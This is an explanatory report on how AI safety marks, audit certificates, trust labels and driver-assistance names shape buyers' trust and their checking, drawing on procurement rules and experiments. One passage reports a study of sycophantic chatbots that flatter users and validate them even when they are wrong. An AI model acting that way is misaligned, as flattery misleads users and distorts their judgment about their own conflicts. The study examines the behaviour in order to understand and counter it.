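# How branded safety features change buyers' risk assessments of AI products

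## What a safety mark tells a buyer, and when it can replace checking

A safety mark is any name, label, seal, report or certificate that a buyer sees as a sign that a product is safe, secure or compliant. Such marks long predate software. In 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010). AI products now carry similar marks, including branded "guardrails", security audit reports and certificates for how a company manages its AI.

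Safety marks matter because the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry. The gap is wide for AI. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports that public bodies often lack the capacity to evaluate the systems they buy or to negotiate with large technology firms. Vendors also invoke trade secrets to shield their algorithms and training data. After a workshop with industry and government, the British technology trade body techUK (2026) concluded that organisations make too many AI purchases without asking the right questions or having the right skills.

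A buyer can do its own due diligence, which means checking a product through questions, document review, tests, pilots and contract terms before committing to it. It can also rely on a safety mark, which makes sense when the mark is informative about the risk the buyer cares about. But a buyer who could easily judge whether it is would need the mark less.

### Who stands behind a mark

Marks differ most in who vouches for the product.

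- **Named safety feature.** The seller gives its product's own protections a brand name, as Salesforce does with the Einstein Trust Layer in its business software.
- **Self-report.** The seller describes its own safeguards, usually on a standard form such as HECVAT, a security questionnaire for vendors to universities that involves no outside audit and, as the software firm SaltyCloud's *HECVAT vs SOC 2* notes, is not a certification.
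- **Independent audit or certificate.** An outside firm examines the seller against a set of criteria and signs the result, as accountants do in a SOC 2 report on a service company's security controls.
- **Regulator's clearance.** A public authority approves a product for some use, as the US government programme FedRAMP does when it certifies cloud services for federal agencies.

Audits, certificates and clearances are third-party marks because someone other than the seller issues them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) bases its assurance method on outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest, which makes their findings more credible. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, most often preferred labels from an unbiased third-party authority. One wanted something centralised so that not everyone could make up their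 own. But the seller may still pay the outsider's fee, and Dranove and Jin caution that whether a certifier deserves more trust than a producer depends on the certifier's incentives.

One programme can mix several types of mark under one name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry of AI services with tiered marks, described in its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. In the lowest tier, a provider fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. In the next, software checks the answers and the provider earns a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) explains that plain self-assessments vary widely in quality and leave customers to interpret them, a weakness the badge does address. Outside assessors are involved only at Level 2, yet the alliance lists the badge as a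 "Level 1 certification", so a buyer who sees the word "certification" still has to find out which tier it refers to.

One mark can also be based on another. FedRAMP's entry-level certification, Class A, is open to cloud providers that have passed an assessment under an approved alternative framework in the previous 12 months, according to *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* by the audit firm Schellman. An agency that relies on this government mark may in effect be relying on a private auditor's work.

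### Where marks enter a purchase

Suppose a university wants an AI tool to summarise advisers' notes on students. It first writes a request stating what the tool must do and which risks matter. The White House budget office's rules for federal agencies, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), assign this step to a team drawn from several departments, which lists potential risks before the agency researches the market. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* summarises British practice as also beginning with expertise, data assessment and an AI impact assessment. A mark shortens this stage by reducing the number of vendors to consider, since the university can ask for a SOC 2 report and drop every vendor without one.

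The next step is the questionnaire, which a mark can replace entirely. Harvard Townsend (2021), then interim chief information officer of Wheaton College in Illinois, told a university security mailing list that the college accepted an independently audited SOC 2 report instead of the HECVAT questionnaire, provided the report showed no significant shortcomings. Issuers use this benefit to sell their marks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* advertises less "questionnaire fatigue".

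In security reviews, UT Austin's *3rd party security assessments minimum requirements* allows an outside assessment to replace the university's own, but rules out vendors' self-assessments and requires a report detailed enough for staff to judge how thorough the work was. For confidential data, a vendor that refuses the university's assessment must supply an outside one; "'Trust us' is not an acceptable response." Virginia Tech (2024) treats an outside report more as a starting point for its own review. It asks for an audit report from within six months of its request, or a letter covering the gap, and its security office then checks the evidence for weaknesses.

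A test or pilot is harder to shorten. Local evaluation, in which a buyer tests the product on its own data or in its own setting, checks things that an auditor working elsewhere has usually not examined, such as whether the tool summarises the buyer's notes correctly. OMB requires federal agencies to test proposed AI systems to the greatest extent practicable. In independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which should resemble the data in actual use and be inaccessible to the vendor. They may let a vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor the work closely and demand results detailed enough to verify or reproduce where practicable. A mark might spare the university some generic security tests at this stage, but it gives little reason to skip the pilot.

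A certificate can shorten the contract, since the vendor can promise to keep it current instead of agreeing to a long list of controls. But it does not establish who pays when the AI gets something wrong, who must report an incident, or what the supplier owes when a third party's component fails. *Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, advises public buyers to settle all of these points.

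FedRAMP goes furthest in letting a mark replace some of a buyer's own checks. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own approval of a cloud service, a provision due to lapse in December 2027. Detailed rules followed in June 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promoted them as a move to "more reusable evidence". An agency may not demand extra material from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies the programme, though FedRAMP (2026) lets agencies ask for clarification. The stated aim, in FedRAMP's *Agency Specific Rules*, is to "avoid duplicative assessment work". The agency still makes its own authorisation decision, reviews the provider's guide to secure settings and answers for the security of its systems, so on paper it avoids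 only repeating work that someone has already done.

### Beliefs, checking and justification

Each case below raises three questions: whether the mark changes what buyers believe about the product, whether it leads them to check less, and, if so, whether checking less is justified.

A survey or experiment can test whether a label changes how safe people think a product is by showing them the product with and without it. Finding out whether the label changes what buyers do requires a record of their conduct, such as which vendors received a questionnaire, who opened the audit report and how long the pilot ran. To judge whether a mark can replace checks, someone has to compare the checks that buyers dropped with what the mark covers and how often it is wrong. Most studies measure only beliefs, which are a poor guide to conduct. A reviewer may think a labelled product is safer but still test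 it because policy requires it. Conduct can also change when beliefs do not. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers whose software carries a mathematical proof of correctness, asks in its title whether such proof is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior".

Displacement here means that a buyer does less due diligence because a mark is present. The term is neutral. Wheaton College's replacement of a questionnaire with an audit report and FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy are both examples, and both may be good uses of scarce staff. Over-reliance is displacement beyond what the mark's actual coverage and accuracy justify. A mark's scope is the systems, risks, period and tests it covers. A buyer who assumes the mark covers a risk outside that scope makes a scope error, which is a common cause of over-reliance.

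### Three views of what marks do

The case for relying on marks comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out for job markets in 1973. A signal is informative when good sellers gain by sending it and bad sellers would lose by it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate brings a seller $200,000 in extra profit. A careful seller can pass the audit for $50,000, while a careless one would first have to spend $300,000 on repairs. The careful seller comes out $150,000 ahead and the careless one would end up $100,000 behind, so only careful sellers apply and a buyer can rationally read the certificate as evidence of care. Kirmani and Rao, reviewing the marketing literature in *No Pain, No Gain* (2000), call this a separating equilibrium. If the auditor instead passes anyone who pays $50,000 and fills in a template, both kinds of seller apply and the certificate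 no longer separates them. That is a pooling equilibrium. (Matters can get worse still, with bad sellers keener on the mark than good ones, which is adverse selection.)

When a safety mark distinguishes safer products from less safe ones, relying on it saves buyers a great deal of work. One audit can serve every customer, and the auditor may know more about security than any of them. Dranove and Jin see the strongest case for systematic disclosure where the information's total value to buyers is high relative to the cost of collecting it. Certification can help even buyers who never read the certificate. In Stahl and Strausz's model (*Certification and Market Transparency*, 2017), certification that sellers initiate is informative "even if unused", presumably because a seller's choice not to apply also gives buyers information. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to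 AI and argues for independent certification as a usable signal for buyers while regulation catches up.

The theory gives less support to named safety features. In Kirmani and Rao's account, a brand name works as a kind of bond because a seller who spends heavily on it loses that investment once customers discover that the product is poor. Customers can judge coffee at the first cup, but a safety layer is meant to stop rare failures, so they may go years without learning whether it works, and may be unable to trace the cause even after a failure. The threat of losing customers is therefore weak.

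Critics of auditing worry about what is lost when marks replace other checks. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote in The Independent in 1994, the year his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* appeared, that audits, often demanding ones, are needed against fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had extended a narrow conception of audit until it displaced other kinds of accountability, especially public, local and face-to-face ones. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* applies this concern to AI, arguing that an inadequate audit gives false assurance and can even create a "permission structure" for badly designed systems. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal AI audits easily become safety-washing, and that external ones are better but need credible standards.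 These arguments concern how institutions go wrong and do not measure how many checks buyers drop.

Marks may also have little effect on buyers. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not know what they meant, and a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels. It also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", in which labels raise trust in a system that people regard as fairly untrustworthy but add nothing once trust has passed a threshold. If that is right, a label that has no effect on trust in one product could still raise trust in a less trusted one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* acknowledges that certification may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough, and proposes to build it into purchasing rules, insurance pricing and investors' due diligence, which would give the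 mark force even if it did not persuade anyone.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether buyers notice how hard a mark is to get. Signalling theorists assume that buyers think about the seller's incentives. Kirmani and Rao describe an older line of research that treats brand names and prices as shortcuts for cognitively "lazy" consumers, and the experiments they review suggest that people do not spontaneously reason as signalling theorists assume. Buyers who take shortcuts will trust a mark that is easy to get about as much as one that is hard to get. For these buyers, what the first view considers sensible delegation becomes the misplaced trust that critics describe, even though the mark is the same.

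### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. All the figures are invented. Suppose that 60% of the tools on the university's list are adequate and 40% have a serious flaw. A certain mark appears on 90% of the adequate tools and on 60% of the inadequate ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a marked tool is inadequate:

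(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.24 / 0.78 ≈ 31%

The mark has lowered the risk modestly, from 40% to 31%. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cost $1 million. For a marked tool, the check is worth 0.31 × 0.50 × $1 million, or about $154,000 using the unrounded risk. That exceeds its cost, so the university should run it.

Another buyer sees the same mark and assumes that only 10% of inadequate tools carry it. The calculation becomes 0.04 / 0.58, so the risk appears to be about 7% and the check seems worth only $34,000. This buyer skips the check and believes it has saved about $66,000, but in expectation it has lost about $54,000. Its only mistake is its estimate of the share of inadequate tools that carry the mark, which a seller has little reason to publish.

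| What the buyer assumes about the mark | Risk in a marked tool | Value of the check | Decision at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of inadequate tools carry it (true here) | 31% | $154,000 | Check |
| About 34% carry it | 20% | $100,000 | Indifferent |
| 10% carry it | 7% | $34,000 | Skip |
| It is unrelated to the risk | 40% | $200,000 | Check |

If the 10% figure were correct, buyers would be right to skip the check, and doing so would not be over-reliance. The decision switches at about 34%, so the mark can replace this check only if it keeps out roughly two thirds of the inadequate tools. Noise in certification weakens the case for skipping the check because it makes the outcomes less informative to buyers. Shapiro and Vu (2025) find this loss of information, along with an opposing effect, in a model of two competing sellers.

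A lenient mark can be more informative when it is missing than when it is present. In the example, a tool without the mark has a probability of 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%, of being inadequate. The mark's absence raises the estimated risk by 33 percentage points, whereas its presence lowered it by nine. The American Economic Association summarises a model of eBay's seller badges that shows the same pattern, in which lacking a badge signals very poor quality when the threshold for earning one is low. So a buyer may reasonably rule out vendors that lack an easy mark without treating the mark as a reason to trust the rest.

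The 50% detection rate applies only if the university's check can find flaws the mark's issuer missed. A check that only repeats the auditor's questions will probably miss much of what the auditor missed. At a 31% risk, a check is no longer worth doing once its chance of catching a remaining flaw falls below about a third. The complaint about duplicated questionnaires is right on this point. The university could use the time saved by dropping them for a different kind of test, such as a pilot on its own notes.

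Scope error causes the same loss even when the mark is strict and accurate. Suppose the mark is a security certificate that keeps out 90% of insecure tools, but the university mainly worries that the tool will misstate what advisers wrote about students. If accurate and inaccurate tools carry the certificate equally often, it provides no evidence about accuracy. The risk of a serious accuracy flaw stays at 40%, as in the last row of the table, and a check for it is worth $200,000. A buyer who assumes the 7% security risk also applies to accuracy skips that check and loses $100,000 in expectation, even if the auditor made no mistake and the seller said nothing false.

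What was assessed can differ from what the buyer receives in any aspect of scope. A report may cover last year's version, or only one part of a service. It may also concern the company rather than the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, demonstrates that a management system for AI exists. To guard against several of these errors, UT Austin accepts only assessments that are less than a year old, examine the latest major release or the version it will receive, cover a substantial majority of the service, and leave scope, methods and findings unredacted. These conditions screen out stale or partial security reports, but a security report that meets them is still not evidence that the tool summarises a student's file correctly.

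## Experiments that put trust labels on AI products

Since 2023, several research groups have asked people to rate AI products with and without a trust label. Some found that the label noticeably raised trust, and others found no effect.

### Labels that raised trust

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, runs the Digital Trust Label, a voluntary certification for online services. Outside auditors check each product against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", and a committee of auditing experts reviews their report. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of applying this label to AI. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender.

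Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the AI and how willing they would be to use it. After the survey introduced the label, they rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

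Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures measure the average change relative to how much the change varied from person to person. The nine-point gain is about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings themselves. Even with the label, people trusted an AI for hiring or diagnosis less than an unlabelled one for music or routes.

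The design probably flatters the label. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing the label in between, and before the second rating the survey had asked everyone whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Respondents could easily guess what the researchers expected. (The Swiss Digital Initiative also contributed 2,500 francs towards the sample, though the researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently.)

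de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random to see a label or not. They ran three studies, published in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, with fictional AI systems and an invented label for "trustworthy AI". On seven-point scales they measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent, and affective trust, the belief that it has good intentions and integrity. They also asked whether people intended to use such systems.

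In the first study, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job through MyJob, an AI system that decides who gets an interview. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use by 1.10. The second study used the same label and scenario with 232 people and found gains about twice as large, at 2.06, 1.53 and 2.21 points. Because the results differ so much between two similar convenience samples, neither study is a reliable guide to the size of the effect. The data may be older than the publication date suggests, because Glaum's 2024 dissertation, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, already describes two experiments of this kind.

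The third study is the most informative. Its 846 participants were recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Cognitive trust averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, affective trust 4.69 and 3.75, and intention to use 4.04 and 3.40. These differences are roughly 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations. Half the participants judged high-stakes systems and half judged low-stakes ones, such as a music recommender. The label had about the same effect in both groups, which conflicts with the Swiss finding that labels matter more when stakes are high. The Swiss evidence on this point is weaker, because Scharowski and colleagues tested the increases for high and low stakes separately and did not test whether one was larger.

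In the third study, the label group read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. The other participants read that the system "has not received a certification label". Uncertified products on the market rarely carry such a notice, so the label's advantage there is probably smaller than in the study.

### Labels that made no difference

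In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of trust seal for AI. The seals generally did not affect trust, but participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal also trusted the AI more. Participants understood verification seals the least, yet verification was what they most wanted for an AI system.

Magdalena Wischnewski, the lead author, then took part in a study of verification in a financial setting. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to an adviser at an online bank. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four advisers:

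- FinBot, an AI adviser with no quality information.
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for its car inspections.
- FinBot with a mathematical proof that its results take the client's risk preferences and goals into account.
- A human adviser, Holger Müller, with a certificate from the chamber of industry and commerce.

Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 for the unlabelled FinBot, 3.06 for the certified version and 3.04 for the verified one, although the researchers had expected it to rise at each step. These differences could easily be due to chance. The human adviser scored 3.27. Ratings of how dependable FinBot seemed were also nearly identical across the three versions. The sample was large enough to make this null result meaningful. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is an increase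 in trust of only about a tenth of a point from the certificate.

The quality information did change one belief. People felt they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked. Their average scores rose from 2.95 without quality information to 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, but only the difference between no information and the proof was statistically reliable. Tausch and colleagues see this as helpful to users. But the scale measured how well people thought they understood the system, and a buyer who feels well informed may see less reason to ask questions.

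The researchers also told half the participants that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between these groups by 1.25 standard deviations, even though participants read that the result was partly due to the market. The outcome affected trust far more than any label, certificate or proof did, although a single outcome in a volatile market is weak evidence about an adviser's quality.

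### Graded labels and products without a label

Unlike a certificate, which is either present or absent, a graded label can also warn buyers off a product, as energy ratings do for appliances. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested such a label on 100 German speakers. It looked like a horizontal traffic light, with a green, yellow or red circle filled in to show how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

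Participants saw 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some with an advertising slogan. They rated how much they trusted each product, how acceptable they found it and whether they intended to use it. All three ratings rose as the label went from red to green. Participants would also pay more for a product with a better label, but the label did not change their view of the brand. The slogans had no effect on trust, so the label did more than promote the product.

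Pfeuffer reports the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For trust, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect was more than 10²³¹. That leaves no doubt that the label affected ratings in this experiment, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of an effect. The setting also made the label more likely to influence ratings. Each participant saw all three colours, and the products were fictional, so anyone who ignored the label had little to judge by except a picture, a logo and perhaps a slogan.

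More surprisingly, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier study of data-privacy labels, where participants rated the products without labels first. A middling rating is reasonable when a label is missing for no particular reason, as it was here, but it is too generous when labels are voluntary, because a company that expects a red label can decline to be rated and still be trusted as if it had a yellow one. Red labels would then tend to disappear from the market. Scharowski and colleagues point out a similar weakness in certificates, since a buyer cannot tell whether a product without one failed the audit or was never audited.

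Labels on other AI products can lower people's trust in an unlabelled one and their intention to use it. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues had everyone rate two AI systems, the second of which never had a label. People who also saw a labelled system rated their cognitive trust in the unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labels. Their intention to use it was 3.03, compared with 3.32. Affective trust was also lower, but the difference could be due to chance. All participants knew that such labels existed and that this system lacked one, so the difference came from seeing a labelled alternative.

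These losses are small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. They matter commercially because a seller can lose trust when a rival obtains a label, even if its own product stays the same. Buyers are right to trust unlabelled products less if the label identifies better products, but if it mainly identifies companies that could afford an audit or were audited early, the loss falls on sellers who may be just as careful. De Almeida and colleagues raise this concern about certification that is slow or biased in which companies it reaches.

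### Why the results conflict

The studies used different rating scales. Converting each to a range of 0 to 100 allows a rough comparison of the average trust ratings.

| Experiment | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third study, cognitive trust | 54.5 | 67.7 | +13.2 |
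| de Almeida and colleagues, third study, affective trust | 45.8 | 61.5 | +15.7 |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified FinBot | 54.0 | 51.5 | −2.5 |
| Tausch and colleagues, verified FinBot | 54.0 | 51.0 | −3.0 |

One proposed explanation is the trust tipping point, the threshold above which a label adds nothing. *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of such a threshold for seals on websites. Adam, Lins and colleagues later found that, on websites above the threshold, certification did not make people more likely to register either. If AI labels work the same way, studies should find an effect only for distrusted products.

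The Swiss data loosely fit this explanation, since the label added more points where trust began lower, but the other experiments do not. Trust in the unlabelled FinBot started at 54.0, and cognitive trust in the unlabelled systems in the British study started at 54.5, yet the label did nothing for FinBot and added 13 points in the British study. High-stakes systems in the British study also began with less cognitive trust than low-stakes ones, but the label helped them no more. Financial advice may have a lower threshold than hiring or music, but unless researchers can specify the threshold in advance, they can use it to explain any failure of the label.

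Another explanation is that a label's effect may depend on the credibility of its issuer. In the Swiss survey, 49% of respondents wanted the government to award labels and 37% a non-governmental organisation, while only 5% named a company. Wischnewski and colleagues found higher trust in the AI among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. But people who trust institutions may also be readier to trust AI, which would produce the same correlation even if the seal had no effect.

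A well-known issuer was not enough to make the label work in the FinBot experiment. Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV because German participants would know it, but its certificate had no effect. The label shown to the British participants did work, although they were told only that a foundation had issued it, not which one. No experiment described here tested the issuer's effect directly by randomly varying who issued the same label while holding everything else constant.

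The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two routes to persuasion, and a trust label can work through either. On the "central" route, people think about the content of a message, such as what an auditor tested and whether it matters for the purchase. They tend to do this when they have both the motivation and the ability. On the "peripheral" route, they rely on a quick cue, such as an official-looking badge. A label's effect should depend on which route people take, so someone who reads the small print of a weak label should discount it, but someone who sees only the badge may not.

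There are signs of both routes. In the Swiss interviews, only two of 12 people found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Survey respondents still rated the importance of that criterion at 81 out of 100, which suggests many valued the phrase without knowing what it covered. But Pfeuffer found that people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the difference between red and green, rather than dismissing the label. de Almeida and colleagues found that a version of their label listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, by 0.55 points for cognitive trust and 0.41 for affective trust. Participants may have weighed the requirements, or the longer list may have just looked more thorough.

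The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the conflict between the two largest label experiments. Participants in the British study read that the labelled system met established criteria "to be considered trustworthy", while those in the German study read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants who believed this disclaimer had good reason not to trust FinBot more when it was certified. If the disclaimer explains the null result, then stating plainly what a certificate covers can keep people from mistakenly assuming it covers more. The experiment cannot confirm this, since nobody saw the certificate without the disclaimer.

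Wording does not so easily explain why trust did not rise for the verified FinBot. Its description promised formal guarantees of correct functioning and disclaimed only standards and appropriate processes. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people may not have understood what a mathematical proof about software means. They also note that the money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the information closely. Both problems would make strong evidence look no better than weak evidence.

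### Beliefs and behaviour

Participants in the FinBot experiment also said how much of the €100,000 they would invest, which is closer to behaviour than a trust rating. The average amounts were €51,673 with the unlabelled FinBot, €54,454 with the certified one and €56,020 with the verified one, but differences of this size could easily be chance. The median was €65,000 for the verified version and €50,000 for the other two, which Tausch and colleagues treat as a hint of an effect. But many people chose round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median a long way. On this evidence, verification changed neither trust nor investment.

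Trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts invested. Even if this relationship were entirely causal, a label that raised trust by half a standard deviation would raise the average investment by about €7,200 out of €100,000. A label that clearly changes beliefs may therefore have only a modest effect on what people do.

A larger experiment tested warnings instead of trust labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no warning, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner stated that the chatbot was AI, the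 second added that it might validate users when they were wrong, and the third also stated that such validation had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But they barely changed how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The banners also did not reduce people's feeling of being understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood.

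The gap between belief and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The effects on belief were small. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a banner as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. They tested each of the two strong banners on feeling in the right and on willingness to make amends. Only one of these four tests met the standard, the one for the most severe banner's effect on willingness to make amends. In the other three, the confidence intervals reached 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations, so a benefit as large as the fall in trust remains possible. The study also recorded only what people intended to do about their conflict, not whether they later apologised.

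Even so, the experiment shows why measuring trust is no substitute for measuring reliance. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have counted the stronger warnings as a success. A study of reassuring labels that measures only trust can mislead in the same way.

Buyers' trust may change again once they have used a product. The website OwnYourAI, summarising an experiment on certified AI, reports that trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did, because the certificate had raised expectations. Tausch and colleagues had predicted a similar backlash after investment losses, but found no clear difference between their advisers. If the backlash is real, it gives sellers some reason not to certify bad products, but only where buyers can see the failure. For example, someone whose loan application an AI wrongly rejects may never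 learn that the decision was a mistake.

### Professional buyers and the missing measure of checking

Almost all participants in these experiments were members of the public, and they judged products that did not exist or that they only imagined using. They could not question the vendor, read an audit report or run a trial. The experiments therefore represent a consumer glancing at a badge reasonably well, but they poorly represent an organisation that spends months choosing software and has specialists to review it.

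No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested AI trust labels on professional buyers. Tausch and colleagues call for such work and suggest studying, for example, people who buy robo-advisers for banks. They expect that professionals' expertise might help them make better use of a mathematical proof. The elaboration likelihood model supports this expectation, since professionals should have more ability and motivation to examine what a label covers. But they also have deadlines and many vendors to assess, which makes them more likely to rely on a label without examining it.

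The closest evidence on professionals comes from *Bridging the Communication Gap*. Most of its 16 interviewees worked with AI, as engineers, developers or managers. They looked at labels that summarised an AI model's accuracy and energy use, modelled on the European Union's energy ratings. One interviewee, a student and software developer, thought the label was perfect for a first look, "to see which model I get started with". Another developer valued it because "it helps me to land on a decision immediately" and saves a lot of time.

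The first developer would use the label to draw up a shortlist and could still test the models on it. The second might skip that testing, which would be displacement. It would also be over-reliance if the label didn't cover what the developer needs to know. These comments show that professionals see a label as a way to save effort, but they don't show how much checking professionals would actually drop, because they were reactions to a prototype in an interview.

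Researchers could directly measure how a safety mark changes buyers' checks by giving procurement staff a realistic vendor file, with the mark included or left out at random, and recording which documents they open, what they ask the vendor and whether they request a pilot. The file could contain one flaw that the mark's audit should have caught and another outside its scope. If staff who saw the mark spent less time looking for the first flaw, they might be sensibly relying on the audit. If they also stopped looking for the second, they would be relying on the mark for something it does not cover.

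## Driver-assistance names and what drivers believe

A car with partial driving automation steers itself and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead. The driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. Carmakers sell these systems under brand names, some of which suggest that the system helps the driver ("ProPilot Assist") and others that it replaces the driver ("Autopilot"). Supervision is a form of checking that a misleading name could reduce, although it isn't due diligence because it happens after the purchase. Researchers can film drivers supervising, so the evidence on behavior is better here than in the label experiments.

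### What people infer from a name alone

Concern about the name "Autopilot" grew after a fatal crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed partly to over-reliance on the system. In 2017, board member Christopher Hart worried that drivers might take the name to mean they could stop paying attention.

In late 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers about five systems then on sale. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), respondents were told the systems' names but not who made them or what they did. Each person answered questions about two names chosen at random. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Six per cent thought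 it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, twice the share for the other systems.

Respondents were given only the name, so the gap must come from the name or from what they had already heard about it. Autopilot had received a lot of press coverage by then, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of its reputation. The names also misled people in the opposite direction. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, yet only about a quarter of respondents thought it was safe to take their hands off while using it.

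Tesla objected that the respondents were not Tesla owners. The objection is fair if the survey is used as evidence of how owners drive, since owners have at least seen the car's warnings and may have read the manual. It matters less for what buyers believe, because people considering their first Tesla are not owners either. But a real buyer would usually know more than the name, from a web page or a test drive.

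### One car under two names

For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never driven a car with partial automation. They all drove the same Cadillac on the road. Its logos were covered, and its Super Cruise system was called "AutonoDrive" for half the drivers and "DriveAssist" for the other half. Within each half, a third learned about the system from a booklet, a third from a video and a third by riding along while a researcher demonstrated it.

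Both versions of the training were accurate and included all the important safety information, but they differed in emphasis. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and flatly. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically lifted his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

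After the training, participants filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway with a researcher beside them, and then answered many of the same questions.

After training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The questionnaire also described eight possible collisions, such as a car in the next lane moving across or a deer walking towards the road. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that the system would avoid the crash without help, although it probably would not have done so in most of them. The AutonoDrive group was also more confident on seven of 18 questions about ordinary driving, and the differences on the other 11 were in the same direction. Its members were more willing to eat, talk on a handheld phone or drive faster than usual while using the system.

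| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that lane lines must be visible | 96% | 76% | Yes |
| Knew, after the drive, that the system does not respond to cars at its sides | 84% | 44% | Yes |
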